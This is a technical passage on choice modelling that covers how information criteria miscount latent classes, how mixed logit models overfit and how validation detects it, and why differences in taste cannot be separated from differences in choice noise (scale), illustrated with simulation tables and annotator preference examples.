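A small class is easy to miss because its few members have to supply the whole rise in log likelihood. In the example with 150 people and 15 extra parameters, BIC requires a rise of 37.6 points. If the new class contains half the sample, each member must contribute 0.5 points. If it contains 10%, each of its 15 members must contribute 2.5 points. Recruiting more people greatly reduces the rise needed per member, and with 1,500 people the same 10% class would need only 0.4 points from each.

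Oliveira-Brochado and Martins (2014), in *Identifying Small Market Segments with Mixture Regression Models*, simulated markets of 300 people who gave ten ratings each. Two large classes had clearly different tastes, and a third class, with 5–10% of people, lay at varying distances from one of them. The first three columns give the share of data sets in which each criterion found all three classes and no more:

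| Criterion | Small class far away | At a medium distance | Close | Too few when close | Too many when close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 58% | 52% | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| AIC3 | 78% | 59% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| BIC | 77% | 61% | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| CAIC | 77% | 60% | 11% | 84% | 5% |
| ICL | 77% | 61% | 10% | 87% | 3% |

BIC and AIC3 do equally well until the small class's tastes are close to those of a large class. BIC then usually merges the two, while AIC3 selects the right number of classes a third of the time and otherwise selects too few or too many equally often, so no criterion is much use in that case. An analyst who finds two classes with BIC has learned very little about whether a minority of 5–10% has somewhat different tastes from the majority.

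Attributes that rise and fall together cause a similar problem. Suppose that one class of annotators likes long answers, another likes detailed ones, and longer answers nearly always contain more detail. Both classes then pick mostly the same answers, and the analyst sees one class. Becker and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor, which shows how many times larger a coefficient's sampling variance becomes because its attribute is correlated with the others. Their simulation used four attributes, two to four classes and nearly 175,000 data sets:

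| Variance inflation factor | AIC3 right | AIC3 too few | BIC right | BIC too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correlation) | 81% | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| 3.0 | 57% | 33% | 45% | 54% |
| 10.7 | 37% | 55% | 26% | 73% |

Analysts often ignore variance inflation factors below 5 or 10 in ordinary regressions, but a factor of 3 was enough to make BIC choose the wrong number of classes more than half the time. An experimenter who designs the options can keep their attributes uncorrelated, but someone who analyses existing products or texts can't control the correlations.

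Both criteria were also less accurate when the data had more classes. Averaged over all levels of correlation, AIC3 gave the right number in 78% of data sets with two classes and 39% of those with four, and BIC did so in 80% and 23%. Both these simulations used ratings. Choices are less informative, so the same numbers of people and questions would probably reveal even fewer classes.

### Why one varied class looks like several

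In the simulations by Becker and colleagues and by Brochado and Martins, all members of a class had exactly the same tastes. Andrews and colleagues let members differ a little, and BIC's mistakes changed direction. The table shows how many data sets led to each number of classes:

| True number | 1 found | 2 found | 3 found | 4 found | 5 found | 6 found | 7 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
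| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

BIC selected the correct number of classes in 95 of 144 data sets and too many in the other 49. The most troubling result is in the first row, where BIC selected between two and five classes for 12 of the 16 populations with a single centre. CAIC, despite its heavier penalty, selected the same number as BIC every time.

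The extra classes arise because a latent class model has no other way to describe differences between members. Suppose that one taste coefficient follows a bell curve, and that its variance is a quarter of the sampling variance of a person's own estimate. A one-class model has to treat all the variation between people as noise. A model with two classes, one a little above the mean and one a little below, comes closer to the truth, and raises the log likelihood by about 0.013 points per person. That is tiny, but it adds up over people, while BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of their number. The second class adds two parameters, a coefficient and a share, so the required rise is ln n:

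| People | Rise from a second class | Rise that BIC requires |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 66 | 8.5 |

Longer questionnaires make this happen sooner. With four times as many answers per person, the rise is about 0.14 points per person, and a couple of dozen people are enough for BIC to favour two classes. An analyst who collects more data to settle the number of classes will therefore find more classes. The bootstrap test doesn't help, because it simulates people who are identical within each class. With enough people, the test will correctly reject a single class because the people aren't all identical, but the analyst may misread this as evidence of two groups.

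A latent class mixed logit or a mixture of normals can capture variation in tastes within a class without adding more classes. This works only to the extent that the assumed distribution within each class has the right shape. If that distribution is symmetric, for example, it may still take two classes to fit a single group whose tastes are skewed.

### Two proofs that more data don't settle the number

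Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison proved in 2013 that a Dirichlet process mixture can fail to find the right number of classes even when every class has exactly the assumed shape. In their example, the data come from one normal distribution, and the model uses normal distributions with the correct variance. As the amount of data grows, the posterior probability that there is one class goes to zero. In 2014 they showed that the posterior also doesn't settle on the true number of classes for many other kinds of mixture.

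The surplus classes come from the prior. With a concentration parameter of α, the prior odds of putting one particular person in a class of her own, against putting all n people in one class, are α to n − 1. Any one such split becomes very unlikely as n grows, but any of the n people could be the exception, so the total odds of some such split stay close to α. The data don't rule these splits out either, because giving one person her own class changes the fit little on average. The surplus classes may be tiny, and an analyst who looked only at the larger ones could still describe the population well. Filippo Ascolani and colleagues showed in 2022 that putting a prior on the concentration parameter, rather than fixing it, can recover the correct number of classes in some settings.

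A finite mixture with a prior on the number of classes avoids this failure if the model is correct, but it has another if the model is even slightly wrong. In 2021, Diana Cai, Trevor Campbell and Tamara Broderick proved that when no finite number of the assumed shapes can reproduce the true distribution exactly, the posterior probability of any given number of classes goes to zero as the data grow. As in the table above, one more class always improves the fit a little, and with enough data even a small improvement favors the larger model. This proof is more worrying for applied work because nobody believes that real tastes follow exact normal distributions.

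With choice data, however, the number of classes can stop growing. If everybody answers the same fixed list of questions, there are only so many possible sets of answers, and a limited number of classes can reproduce any shares of them that a mixing distribution implies. For example, a continuous distribution and a two-class model gave identical data for three answers to one repeated question. The number of classes at which growth stops depends partly on the questionnaire and needn't equal the number of groups.

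In *Order selection in finite mixtures of linear regressions*, Depraetere and Vandebroek tested 18 ways of choosing the number of classes on realistic samples that broke the model's assumptions in several ways. None was consistently the best, but ICL and a criterion with twice BIC's penalty were among the most successful. When Oliveira-Brochado and Martins tried the criterion with the doubled penalty, it found their small, close class in 3% of data sets. A heavy penalty protects against adding classes that only make up for a wrong assumption, but it also removes small groups that exist.

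Depraetere and Vandebroek found one precaution that raised the success rates of all 18 methods, which was to pull each class's noise variance towards that of a single regression fitted to everybody. Without it, a class in a mixture of regressions can shrink to a handful of ratings that happen to lie almost exactly on a line. Its noise variance then falls to nearly zero, and its contribution to the log likelihood becomes enormous. A logit has no separate noise variance, but a small class whose members always choose the same option can still end up with extremely large coefficients.

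### Does the number have to be right?

In the statistics blog post *Number of components in a mixture*, Xi'an (2011) doubts that the number of classes can be estimated without a clear definition of a class. If everyone in a class must have identical tastes, a population whose tastes follow a bell curve has as many classes as people. If tastes may vary within a class, the analyst has to specify how much and in what pattern, and the number of classes depends on that choice. BIC was wrong to split a single population in the 12 data sets under the second definition, but under the first, even the highest count among them was too low.

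Andrews and colleagues argue that the overcounts in their study shouldn't necessarily count as overfitting, because additional classes may be the best way for the model to represent differences between members. They also point to an earlier simulation by Marco Vriens, Michel Wedel and Tom Wilms, in which the latent class model always had the true number of classes and predicted no better than separate regressions for each person. The latent class model did predict better in their own study, where they used BIC to choose the number, and they suspect that the extra classes contributed.

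The argument is plausible, but the two studies differed in other ways, and neither compared the true number of classes with a larger one on the same data. Some recovery results from the previous section are evidence against it. In the 16 populations with a single centre, latent class estimates were hardly better than the population average, even though most of those models had several classes. The mixture of normals in the 2023 simulation also did much better with the true number of classes than with too many.

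An analyst who only wants forecasts can choose the number of classes that best predicts choices left out of the estimation, without claiming that the classes exist. A firm that plans a separate product for each class needs stronger evidence that they do. It could also fit a latent class mixed logit, which lets tastes vary within each class, and check whether the same classes remain.

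## How do heterogeneity models overfit, and how is it detected?

A model overfits when its estimates reflect chance patterns in one sample that won't recur in the next. A latent class model can overfit by having too many classes. A mixed logit with a single bell curve can also overfit, because a bell curve over many tastes has a surprising number of parameters.

### Counting the parameters

With K taste coefficients, a normal mixing distribution has K means, K variances and K(K − 1)/2 covariances, one for each pair of tastes. The number of covariances grows roughly with the square of K:

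| Model | 12 coefficients | 48 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Single logit | 12 | 48 |
| Mixed logit without covariances | 24 | 96 |
| Latent class logit with four classes | 51 | 195 |
| Mixed logit with all covariances | 90 | 1,224 |
| Mixture of three normals with all covariances | 272 | 3,674 |

The 2023 simulation had up to 48 part-worths and 600 respondents. At that size, a single normal has about two parameters per respondent and a mixture of three normals has about six, which may be part of why mixtures of normals did so badly there.

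Badly estimated covariances do harm because the model uses them to infer one taste from another. Suppose an analyst knows the exact tastes of 100 people, and these tastes are unrelated in the population. The sample covariances still won't be exactly zero. If the analyst uses them without correction to predict one of a new person's tastes from all her others, the error variance is larger than from guessing the mean. It is 13% larger when there are 12 tastes and 92% larger when there are 48. With 600 people, these figures fall to 2% and 9%. Real analysts have to infer everyone's tastes from a few choices, so their covariances are even less accurate.

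Cherchi and Guevara (2012), in *A Monte Carlo experiment to analyze the curse of dimensionality*, simulated choices with different numbers of attributes, sample sizes and covariance structures. As the number of coefficients grew, maximum simulated likelihood suffered from a lack of empirical identification, meaning the sample couldn't determine the parameters even though the model is identified in theory. Expectation maximization (EM) was much less prone to this problem. The Laplace approximation did poorly because it has to invert large matrices. When maximum simulated likelihood worked, though, it recovered the true parameters best and was fastest. *Maximum simulated likelihood and expectation maximization methods*, a follow-up with panel data, again found EM more robust to a large number of coefficients, but EM didn't recover the true scale.

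Cherchi and Guevara attribute the difficulty to the number of draws needed, which grows exponentially with the number of parameters. As a rough illustration, if half of all draws for each coefficient are compatible with a person's choices, then only one simulated person in 4,096 is compatible on all of them with 12 coefficients, and one in about 280 trillion with 48.

### When too few draws hide the problem

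Chiou and Walker (2007) showed in *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods* that estimation can appear to succeed when it uses too few simulation draws, so an analyst may miss a problem that an outright failure would reveal.

One of their examples uses 434 households that chose between five telephone services, two with charges for extra calls (measured) and three without (flat). The model gives each household a liking for measured services and a separate liking for flat ones, both normally distributed. Choices depend only on differences in utility, so only the gap between the two likings matters, and the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances. Any split of the same total fits equally well. Yet the software produced these standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets:

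| Draws | Measured services | Flat services | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random | 0.81 (0.81) | 2.91 (0.94) | 3.02 |
| 5,000 random | 3.07 (1.06) | 0.24 (1.20) | 3.08 |
| 1,000 Halton | 2.65 (0.85) | 1.51 (0.69) | 3.05 |

An analyst who used 2,000 random draws would conclude that households differ only in their liking for flat services, while one who used 5,000 would conclude the opposite. The standard error calculation failed only with 2,000 Halton draws, although it should fail whenever the likelihood is flat in some direction.

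Simulating with a single draw per person shows how this can happen. Each person's coefficient is then μ + σz, where z is a known random number, so her utility from an attribute x is μx + σ(zx). This is an ordinary logit with an extra attribute, zx, created by the random draw. The log likelihood of an ordinary logit has a single peak, so the program finds an estimate of σ whether or not the mixed logit is identified. As the number of draws increases, the simulated likelihood approaches the true one, but at intermediate numbers some of the artificial peak remains.

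Chiou and Walker also simulated people who each made one choice between five options, with a true standard deviation of 2.0 in their liking for three of them. In theory this model is identified:

| Random draws | Estimate from 50 people | Estimate from 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 (0.25) | 0.00 (0.02) |
| 10 | 0.76 (0.85) | 0.15 (0.06) |
| 100 | No convergence | 1.77 (0.22) |
| 1,000 | No convergence | 2.38 (0.32) |

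Fifty people are too few to distinguish a large standard deviation from a very large one, so the failure to converge with 100 draws is the correct result. The estimate of 0.15 from 10,000 people is also worrying, because it looks precise but is less than a tenth of the true value. The error is due only to the number of draws.

Most applied work at the time used 200 to 300 draws. In a study of where 3,132 households bought DVDs, estimates of how much tastes for video shops varied were significant at the 1% level with 200 random draws, but with 1,000 the estimation didn't converge. In another example, with eight coefficients and 2,000 simulated choices, the standard error of one estimated standard deviation rose from 0.12 with 250 random draws to 0.20 with 1,000 and 0.44 with 2,000. Analysts who increase the number of draws usually check whether the coefficients stabilize, but Chiou and Walker's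 results suggest checking the standard errors just as closely.

### New choices, new people and new options

A model can fit chance patterns in the choices themselves, and using more draws doesn't prevent this. To detect it, the analyst estimates the model on part of the data and checks its predictions on the rest. What the check establishes depends on which data were held out.

Many studies hold out a few choices from each person. This tests whether the model can predict what the same people will choose next, which is the right test for a shop that wants to send personal offers to its existing customers. But a method can pass this test without describing the population. In the earlier example, 70% of people like longer answers and 30% dislike them. After 15 comparisons of answers one unit apart, an analyst could predict that each person will make the choice that person has made most often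 so far. This rule would be right 88% of the time, but it couldn't predict a new person's choices. A latent class logit that wrongly put the two classes at 50% each would also get 88%, because after 15 choices the class shares hardly affect anyone's posterior.

Holding out people exposes this error. The model with equal classes predicts that half of new people will choose the longer answer, but 65% do. This tests the estimated distribution of tastes, which a firm needs to forecast sales to the public. Holding out people requires splitting the data by person. If the analyst splits a table of choices at random, most people end up in both the training and test sets, and the test again measures how well the model predicts new choices by the same people.

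Neither check tests whether the model can predict choices when an option is added that wasn't available when the data were collected. In the diet product study, the single logit and the four-class model gave different predictions of what the new product's buyers would otherwise choose, and more data on choices among the existing products wouldn't directly show which was right. To test such predictions, the analyst has to withhold an option from the estimation data or wait until the available options change. *Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)* (2017) recommends the second approach and gives the example of McFadden, who forecast the share of travellers who would use the Bay Area Rapid Transit system once it opened, and later compared the forecast with the actual share.

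Better fit doesn't guarantee better predictions. In *Validation of a multi modal transit route choice model*, a model that allowed for overlap between routes fitted the base period better than one that didn't, but its predictions were not clearly better.

### How often do researchers check?

Parady, Ory and Walker (2020), in *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, reviewed transport studies published between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 92% reported how well the model fitted and 64.6% drew some policy-relevant inference, such as a value of time, but only 18.1% reported any validation measure. Parady (2020), in *Basic inference and validation in discrete choice modeling*, counts 226 articles, so about 41 had tested their models on other data. About nine of them, or 4% of all the articles, used external validation, with data from another time or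 place or from a different method of collection. The rest used internal validation, with other data from the same population. Holding out choices and holding out people are both forms of internal validation.

The review covered choices of destination, mode and route. *Size Matters* (2022), a later review with similar selection criteria, makes clear that the earlier review left out stated preference surveys. The percentages may therefore differ for conjoint studies, or any survey in which researchers can easily add a few questions for testing.

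Parady argues that validation matters even to the many researchers who want to understand behaviour and have no interest in prediction, because an overfitted model has unreliable coefficients, so any conclusions they draw from it about behaviour are doubtful too. That seems right, though a model can predict well and still have the wrong coefficients, so validation is necessary but not sufficient.

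### Fewer covariances

The most direct way to reduce overfitting is to set some or all covariances to zero. With 48 coefficients, removing all the covariances cuts the number of parameters from 1,224 to 96. In the example of 100 people with unrelated tastes, it also removes the 92% of extra error.

Assuming that tastes are uncorrelated loses information if they are in fact correlated. Knowing one taste reduces the error variance in predicting another by 36% if their correlation is 0.6, but by only 1% if it is 0.1. Even when the analyst knows the exact tastes of 100 people, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so correlations as small as 0.1 aren't worth estimating from a sample of that size.

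The restriction can also be wrong because of how the analyst codes the attributes. Suppose people's tastes for brands A, B and C are independent and have equal variance. If A is the baseline, the coefficients on B and C measure how much more a person likes each brand than A. Someone who dislikes A tends to have high values for both, so the two coefficients have a correlation of 0.5.

### Letting held-out answers set the penalty

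Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia (2007), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation*, keep the covariances but control how far individual estimates can move from the average. For ratings, their method chooses everybody's coefficients so as to minimise

Σₙ (squared errors of person n) + ψ Σₙ (βₙ − β₀)ᵀ D⁻¹ (βₙ − β₀)

where β₀ is the population mean and D plays the role of the covariance matrix. The method estimates D as well, but fixes the sum of its diagonal elements at one. Otherwise the program could make the penalty disappear by making D very large. For choices, a logit loss replaces the squared errors.

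With one attribute coded +1 or −1, the penalty gives a person's own estimate a weight of T/(T + ψ) after T ratings. If ψ is 4, the shrinkage is the same as in the earlier hierarchical example with a noise variance of 4 and a taste variance of 1. In hierarchical Bayes, the amount of shrinkage depends partly on the priors that the analyst chose for μ and Σ. Evgeniou and colleagues instead choose ψ by cross-validation, holding out part of the data, predicting it with each candidate value of ψ, and repeating this with other parts. Each person has her own coefficients, so the held-out answers come from people whose other answers are in the estimation data, and the method tunes shrinkage to predict those same people's answers.

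Chen and colleagues extend this to populations with several groups. They give each person two sets of coefficients, her own and those of her class, and penalize the distance between the class coefficients of every pair of people. Because the distance isn't squared, the penalty's pull stays constant as two people's class coefficients get closer, so many pairs end up with identical class coefficients, and these people form a class. The pull of a squared penalty would weaken as the coefficients got closer, so it would rarely make them exactly equal.

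Different penalty strengths produce different divisions of the population, including one with everybody in one class. Chen and colleagues then apply the penalty of Evgeniou and colleagues within each class, using either a full matrix D or one with equal variances and no covariances. They use cross-validation to choose the division, the amount of shrinkage and the type of matrix together.

They tested the method on simulated choices in 56 conditions. It had the smallest error in recovering tastes, or was statistically tied for it, in 31 of them, and did the same for predicting held-out choices in 42. The table shows average recovery errors for two classes and 16 noisy choices per person:

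| Variance within classes | Latent classes | Mixture of normals | Single-centre penalty | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

When members of a class hardly differ, a plain latent class logit performs much better than all three alternatives. The mixture of normals had far too little shrinkage in these conditions, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its priors. Their own method outperformed the others most clearly when differences within classes were moderate.

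In a survey of 188 people choosing hotels, they estimated the models on ten choices per person and predicted two more. The first column below converts their log likelihoods into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the option a person went on to choose:

| Model | Probability given to the actual choice | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Latent classes | 40% | 59% |
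| Mixture of normals | 36% | 64% |
| Single-centre penalty | 39% | 61% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 40% | 63% |

The mixture of normals made the most correct predictions but had the worst held-out log likelihood. This can happen when a model is overconfident, because the log likelihood penalizes a wrong prediction made with 95% probability much more than one made with 50%. The percentage of correct predictions doesn't reflect the model's confidence, so an analyst checking for overfitting should also report the held-out log likelihood.

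### A fixed grid of tastes

Fox and colleagues, who proved the identification theorem described earlier, proposed a simple fixed-grid estimator in 2011. The analyst lists many possible sets of tastes, which form the grid, and calculates the choice probabilities for each. Regressing the observed choices (one for the chosen option, zero for the others) on these probabilities gives the share of people with each set of tastes. The shares can't be negative and must sum to one. Unlike a latent class logit, this regression has no inferior local optima, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the mixing distribution.

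In practice, the grid estimator gives most points a share of zero. Heiss, Hetzenecker and Osterhaus (2019), in *Nonparametric Estimation of the Random Coefficients Model*, list applications that gave positive shares to 53 of 8,626 points, 194 of 83,251, and no more than five of 10,001. They proved that the estimator is a special case of the LASSO, a regression method that limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many of them to zero. Because neighbouring grid points imply almost the same choices, the regression tends to keep one of them more or less at random and drop the others. It would therefore be a mistake to interpret five remaining points as five types of people.

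The correction adds a limit on the sum of the squared shares, which turns the LASSO into an elastic net. One point with a share of 0.2 adds 0.04 to that sum, while two points with shares of 0.1 together add 0.02, so neighbouring points tend to split a share between them. Cross-validation determines how tight the limit is.

Heiss and colleagues tested both versions on populations in which two tastes followed a mixture of two normals. The error in this table is the root mean squared difference between the estimated and true cumulative distributions:

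| People | Grid points | Error, original | Error, elastic net | Points used, original | Points used, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.085 | 0.055 | 10 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.102 | 0.063 | 14 | 104 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 12 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 21 | 88 |

With 1,000 people, a finer grid made both versions less accurate, even though it should allow a closer approximation. With 10,000 people, only the elastic net benefited from the finer grid. The elastic net also did better in a second experiment, where the true distribution consisted of separate grid points. But the experiment with normals is the fairer test, because the points in the second experiment all had equal shares, which is the pattern that a limit on squared shares favours.

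They also applied both versions to Bhat's business travellers between Toronto and Montreal. Of 100 grid points for the coefficient on travel time, the original estimator used five and the elastic net used 75. The elastic net's distribution seemed to have two peaks. The average coefficient was almost the same in both versions, and close to the average in a mixed logit with a normal distribution. But compared with the elastic net, the original estimator predicted responses to a change in travel time that were up to 1.8 times as large, and the normal mixed logit predicted responses up to 4.5 times as large. We can't tell from the data which prediction is right, because each traveller appears only once and nobody observed what happened when travel times changed.

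Only one coefficient varied in that application, and only two varied in the simulations. A grid with ten values for each of 12 coefficients would have a trillion points, so fixed grids are practical only when the analyst lets a few tastes vary.

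## How can different tastes be told apart from different amounts of noise?

A person's coefficients affect her choices in a logit only after multiplication by her scale. If λ is her scale and β her tastes, she chooses option i with probability

P(i) = exp(λβ·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λβ·xⱼ)

Doubling λ has the same effect as doubling every element of β, so an analyst can estimate the product λβ but not λ and β separately. Analysts usually set λ to one for everybody. If some people choose more noisily than others, the difference appears in their estimated tastes.

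Suppose annotators care about how detailed and how long an answer is. The table shows how often three of them choose the more detailed of two answers that differ by one unit of detail. In each heading, the first number is the annotator's coefficient on detail and the second is the coefficient on length.

| The more detailed answer is | (2, −1) | (4, −2) | (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally long | 88% | 98% | 27% |
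| One unit longer | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Two units longer | 50% | 50% | 95% |

The annotators with (2, −1) and (4, −2) make the same trade-off, since each will accept two more units of length for one more unit of detail. They would rank any set of answers identically, but the one with (4, −2) follows the ranking more consistently. The annotator with (−1, 2) has different tastes. A latent class logit could yield two classes in a population that mixes (2, −1) with (4, −2), and also in one that mixes (2, −1) with (−1, 2). One kind of answer would suit everybody in the first population, but not in the second.

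The ratio of the coefficients distinguishes these two cases, because scale cancels out of it. But a difference in ratios doesn't show which taste differs. If one annotator has coefficients of (2, −1) on detail and length and another has (4, −1), the second may care twice as much about detail, or she may choose twice as consistently and mind length half as much. Both descriptions imply the same choices from every set of answers. With only one attribute there is no ratio, so a stronger taste can't be distinguished from more consistent choices.

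### A model with both tastes and scale

From 1999 onwards, Jordan Louviere and several co-authors argued that choice modellers had neglected scale. In their view, much of what a mixed logit reports as differences in taste is really people choosing more or less randomly. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a working paper that appeared in Marketing Science in 2010, built a model to measure how much. It gives person n the coefficients

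βₙ = σₙb + γηₙ + (1 − γ)σₙηₙ

where b is the vector of average tastes and ηₙ is the person's own departure from it, with a normal distribution. σₙ is her scale, which follows a lognormal distribution with a mean of one. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how far scale also stretches the departures. If σₙ is one for everybody, the model becomes an ordinary mixed logit with normal tastes. If all the departures are zero, only scale varies, and everybody makes the same trade-offs.

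Fiebig and colleagues fitted the models to ten surveys on subjects that included medical tests, mobile phones, holidays and pizza delivery. The generalized model had the best BIC and CAIC in seven surveys, and the scale-only model had the best in the other three. The scale-only model adds one parameter to an ordinary logit, whereas normally distributed tastes for ten attributes add 55 variances and covariances. Judging by the gain in fit, scale mattered more for medical decisions and mobile phones than for pizza, holidays and charge cards. They tentatively suggest that people differ more in scale when the options are complex.

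They also tested whether the model can recover the amount of variation in scale. In 20 simulated data sets, each with 79 people who made 32 choices, the true value of the parameter for this variation was 0.890 and the average estimate was 0.891. But the choices were simulated from the generalized model itself, so the test shows that the estimator works when scale varies in the way the model assumes. It doesn't show what the estimate would be if the coefficients moved together for some other reason.

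### Why a scale term improves the fit

Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012) that the two cannot be separated. They accept that people may differ in scale, but argue that multiplying a random scale by random tastes just produces another distribution of coefficients. A better fit may therefore only mean that this distribution has a more suitable shape.

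They illustrated the point with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. They fitted five models with and without a lognormal scale term:

| How tastes vary | Log likelihood without scale term | With scale term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −11,378.7 | −10,257.3 | 1,121.4 |
| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 | 296.1 |
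| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

The gain of about 300 points for one extra parameter is large, but it may come from a better description of tastes rather than from differences in scale between people. A normal variable multiplied by a lognormal one has a skewed distribution with long tails, which may fit tastes better than the normal does. The product of two lognormals is another lognormal, so the scale term in the last row adds nothing that the model didn't already contain, and Hess and Rose attribute the remaining 2.8 points to simulation error.

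The uncorrelated lognormal with a scale term and the correlated lognormal without one are the same model, apart from a restriction that doesn't bind here. Both have five parameters and their log likelihoods differ by 0.2, so the choices can't distinguish differences in scale from correlated tastes. An analyst who used the first model would report very large and highly significant differences in scale, while one who used the second would report that people who care more about time also tend to care more about cost, with a correlation of about 0.75 between the logarithms of the two coefficients.

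In the first row, the estimated value of an hour fell from 38 Danish kroner in the single logit to 9 in the model that allowed only for differences in scale. If people had differed only in scale, allowing for it should have left the trade-off between time and money roughly unchanged.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, extended the argument to models with many coefficients. Suppose people who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also respond strongly to cheap loans, so the two coefficients are positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing tend to want rebates, which lowers the correlation, while differences in scale raise it. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine all these influences, and no analysis of the choices could separate them.

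A mixed logit with all covariances already allows for differences in scale, which are one reason coefficients rise and fall together. With 12 coefficients, it has 66 correlations. The generalized logit, in its usual form with uncorrelated departures from the mean coefficients, replaces them all with one scale parameter. It is therefore a restricted mixed logit, despite its name, and its scale parameter captures as much of the correlation as one parameter can, whether or not scale caused it.

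Many surveys need a constant for each option, which measures its general appeal apart from the listed attributes. When Fiebig and colleagues multiplied these constants by scale, their scale-only model often produced absurdly large estimates, probably because some people choose the same option nearly every time. So they left the constants unscaled. Hess and Train reply that noisier choices would shrink every coefficient, including the constants, so a parameter that multiplies only some of them doesn't measure scale.

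Hess and Train make the stronger case, though the dispute is more about how to interpret the model than how useful it is. Fiebig and colleagues themselves write that a difference in scale is "observationally equivalent" to a proportional change in all tastes. Their ten surveys are good evidence that a single parameter can often describe much of the way coefficients move together, which is useful when estimating the full set of covariances would overfit, but they don't show that people differ in how noisily they choose. The Choice Modelling Academy now teaches, in its 2025 slides, that correlated coefficients allow for differences in scale but cannot separate them from differences in taste.

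The analyst needs information beyond the choices themselves to learn about scale. Hess and Rose suggest linking scale to measured features of the respondent or the question, or to separate measures of how engaged people were with the survey. These links can still be ambiguous. If people who answer quickly have smaller coefficients, they may be choosing carelessly, or they may care little about the listed attributes.

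For many purposes, the analyst doesn't need to separate tastes from noise. Forecasting choices under the same conditions requires only λβ, the product of scale and taste coefficients, and comparing trade-offs between people requires only ratios of coefficients. The distinction matters when the noise comes from the survey. A respondent whose answers are noisy because she is bored should choose more consistently when she spends her own money, but a respondent with weak tastes would not.

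### Classes that differ only in scale

The same problem is more visible in latent class models because analysts tend to name and interpret each class. Sawtooth Software's *Scale Constraints*, a manual page for a widely used conjoint program, warns that latent class analysis sometimes forms classes that differ mainly in response error. A sign of this is that the classes' coefficients are proportional, as in (2, −1) and (4, −2).

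Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt proposed scale-adjusted latent classes in 2005 to deal with this. Their model sorts people in two ways at once. One set of classes differs in tastes, and the other, usually with just two members, differs in scale. Each person belongs to one of each:

| | Less consistent (scale 1) | More consistent (scale 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Likes detail | (2, −1) | (4, −2) |
| Likes length | (−1, 2) | (−2, 4) |

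An ordinary latent class logit would need four classes for this population, or 27 parameters with six attributes. The scale-adjusted version needs 15. Thirteen of these are the parameters of an ordinary two-class model, and the other two are the second scale and the share of people who have it. This count assumes that scale is unrelated to taste, so that the more consistent people are equally common in both taste classes.

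In a survey of 185 people about coffee makers, Magidson and Vermunt found five taste classes both with and without the adjustment. The adjusted model fitted better by BIC and put 37% of people in a different class than the unadjusted model did. It estimated that about half of the respondents had a scale 11 times that of the others.

In a second survey, 176 people made 18 choices between television sets. Each model included one class of people who were assumed to choose at random. Once the model allowed for two levels of scale, it assigned most of these people to the less consistent groups within the two largest taste classes. The time people took to finish the survey predicted their scale but not their tastes, which is the kind of outside evidence that Hess and Rose ask for.

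The adjustment also reversed a finding about price. One class looked the least sensitive to price in the ordinary model but the most sensitive in the adjusted one. Its members took 4.4 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 in the other two main classes, and all their coefficients were small, which had hidden how much weight they gave to price. Dividing each class's price coefficient by its coefficient on another feature, such as screen size, would have given some warning of this without a model of scale.

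Magidson (2018) presents the scale-adjusted model as a remedy for two practical problems. Choosing the number of classes by BIC often gives too many to interpret, and differences in scale make those classes harder to understand. Hess and Train object that an ordinary latent class model already allows for differences in scale, since two classes can have proportional coefficients. The adjustment adds a single pattern of variation within each taste class. If members of a class differ in ways other than noise that make their coefficients grow or shrink together, the scale parameter will capture that too. An ordinary model with a freely estimated class for each combination of taste and scale can always fit at least as well. The scale-adjusted model still describes such a population with fewer parameters, and it may keep a firm from designing two products for people who want the same one, but it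 can't establish why one group's coefficients are larger.

### People who decide in different ways

All the models so far assume that people multiply each attribute by its coefficient and add up the results. Some people decide in other ways, and their choices can look as if they come from unusual tastes.

The simplest departure is to ignore an attribute. Suppose all annotators have coefficients of 2 on detail and −1 on length, but half of them never check length. The model would find one class with coefficients (2, −1) and another with (2, 0). These estimates describe the choices correctly, but the second class isn't indifferent to length. If its members later had to read the answers in full, they would choose like the first class.

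Cut-offs can also be mistaken for differences in taste. Suppose an annotator rejects any answer longer than 500 words and otherwise picks the more detailed one. She will seem to dislike length intensely in a survey that pairs 300-word answers with 600-word ones, but indifferent to it in a survey where every answer has between 100 and 400 words. If annotators see different sets of answers, a latent class logit may split them into two classes even though they all follow the same rule.

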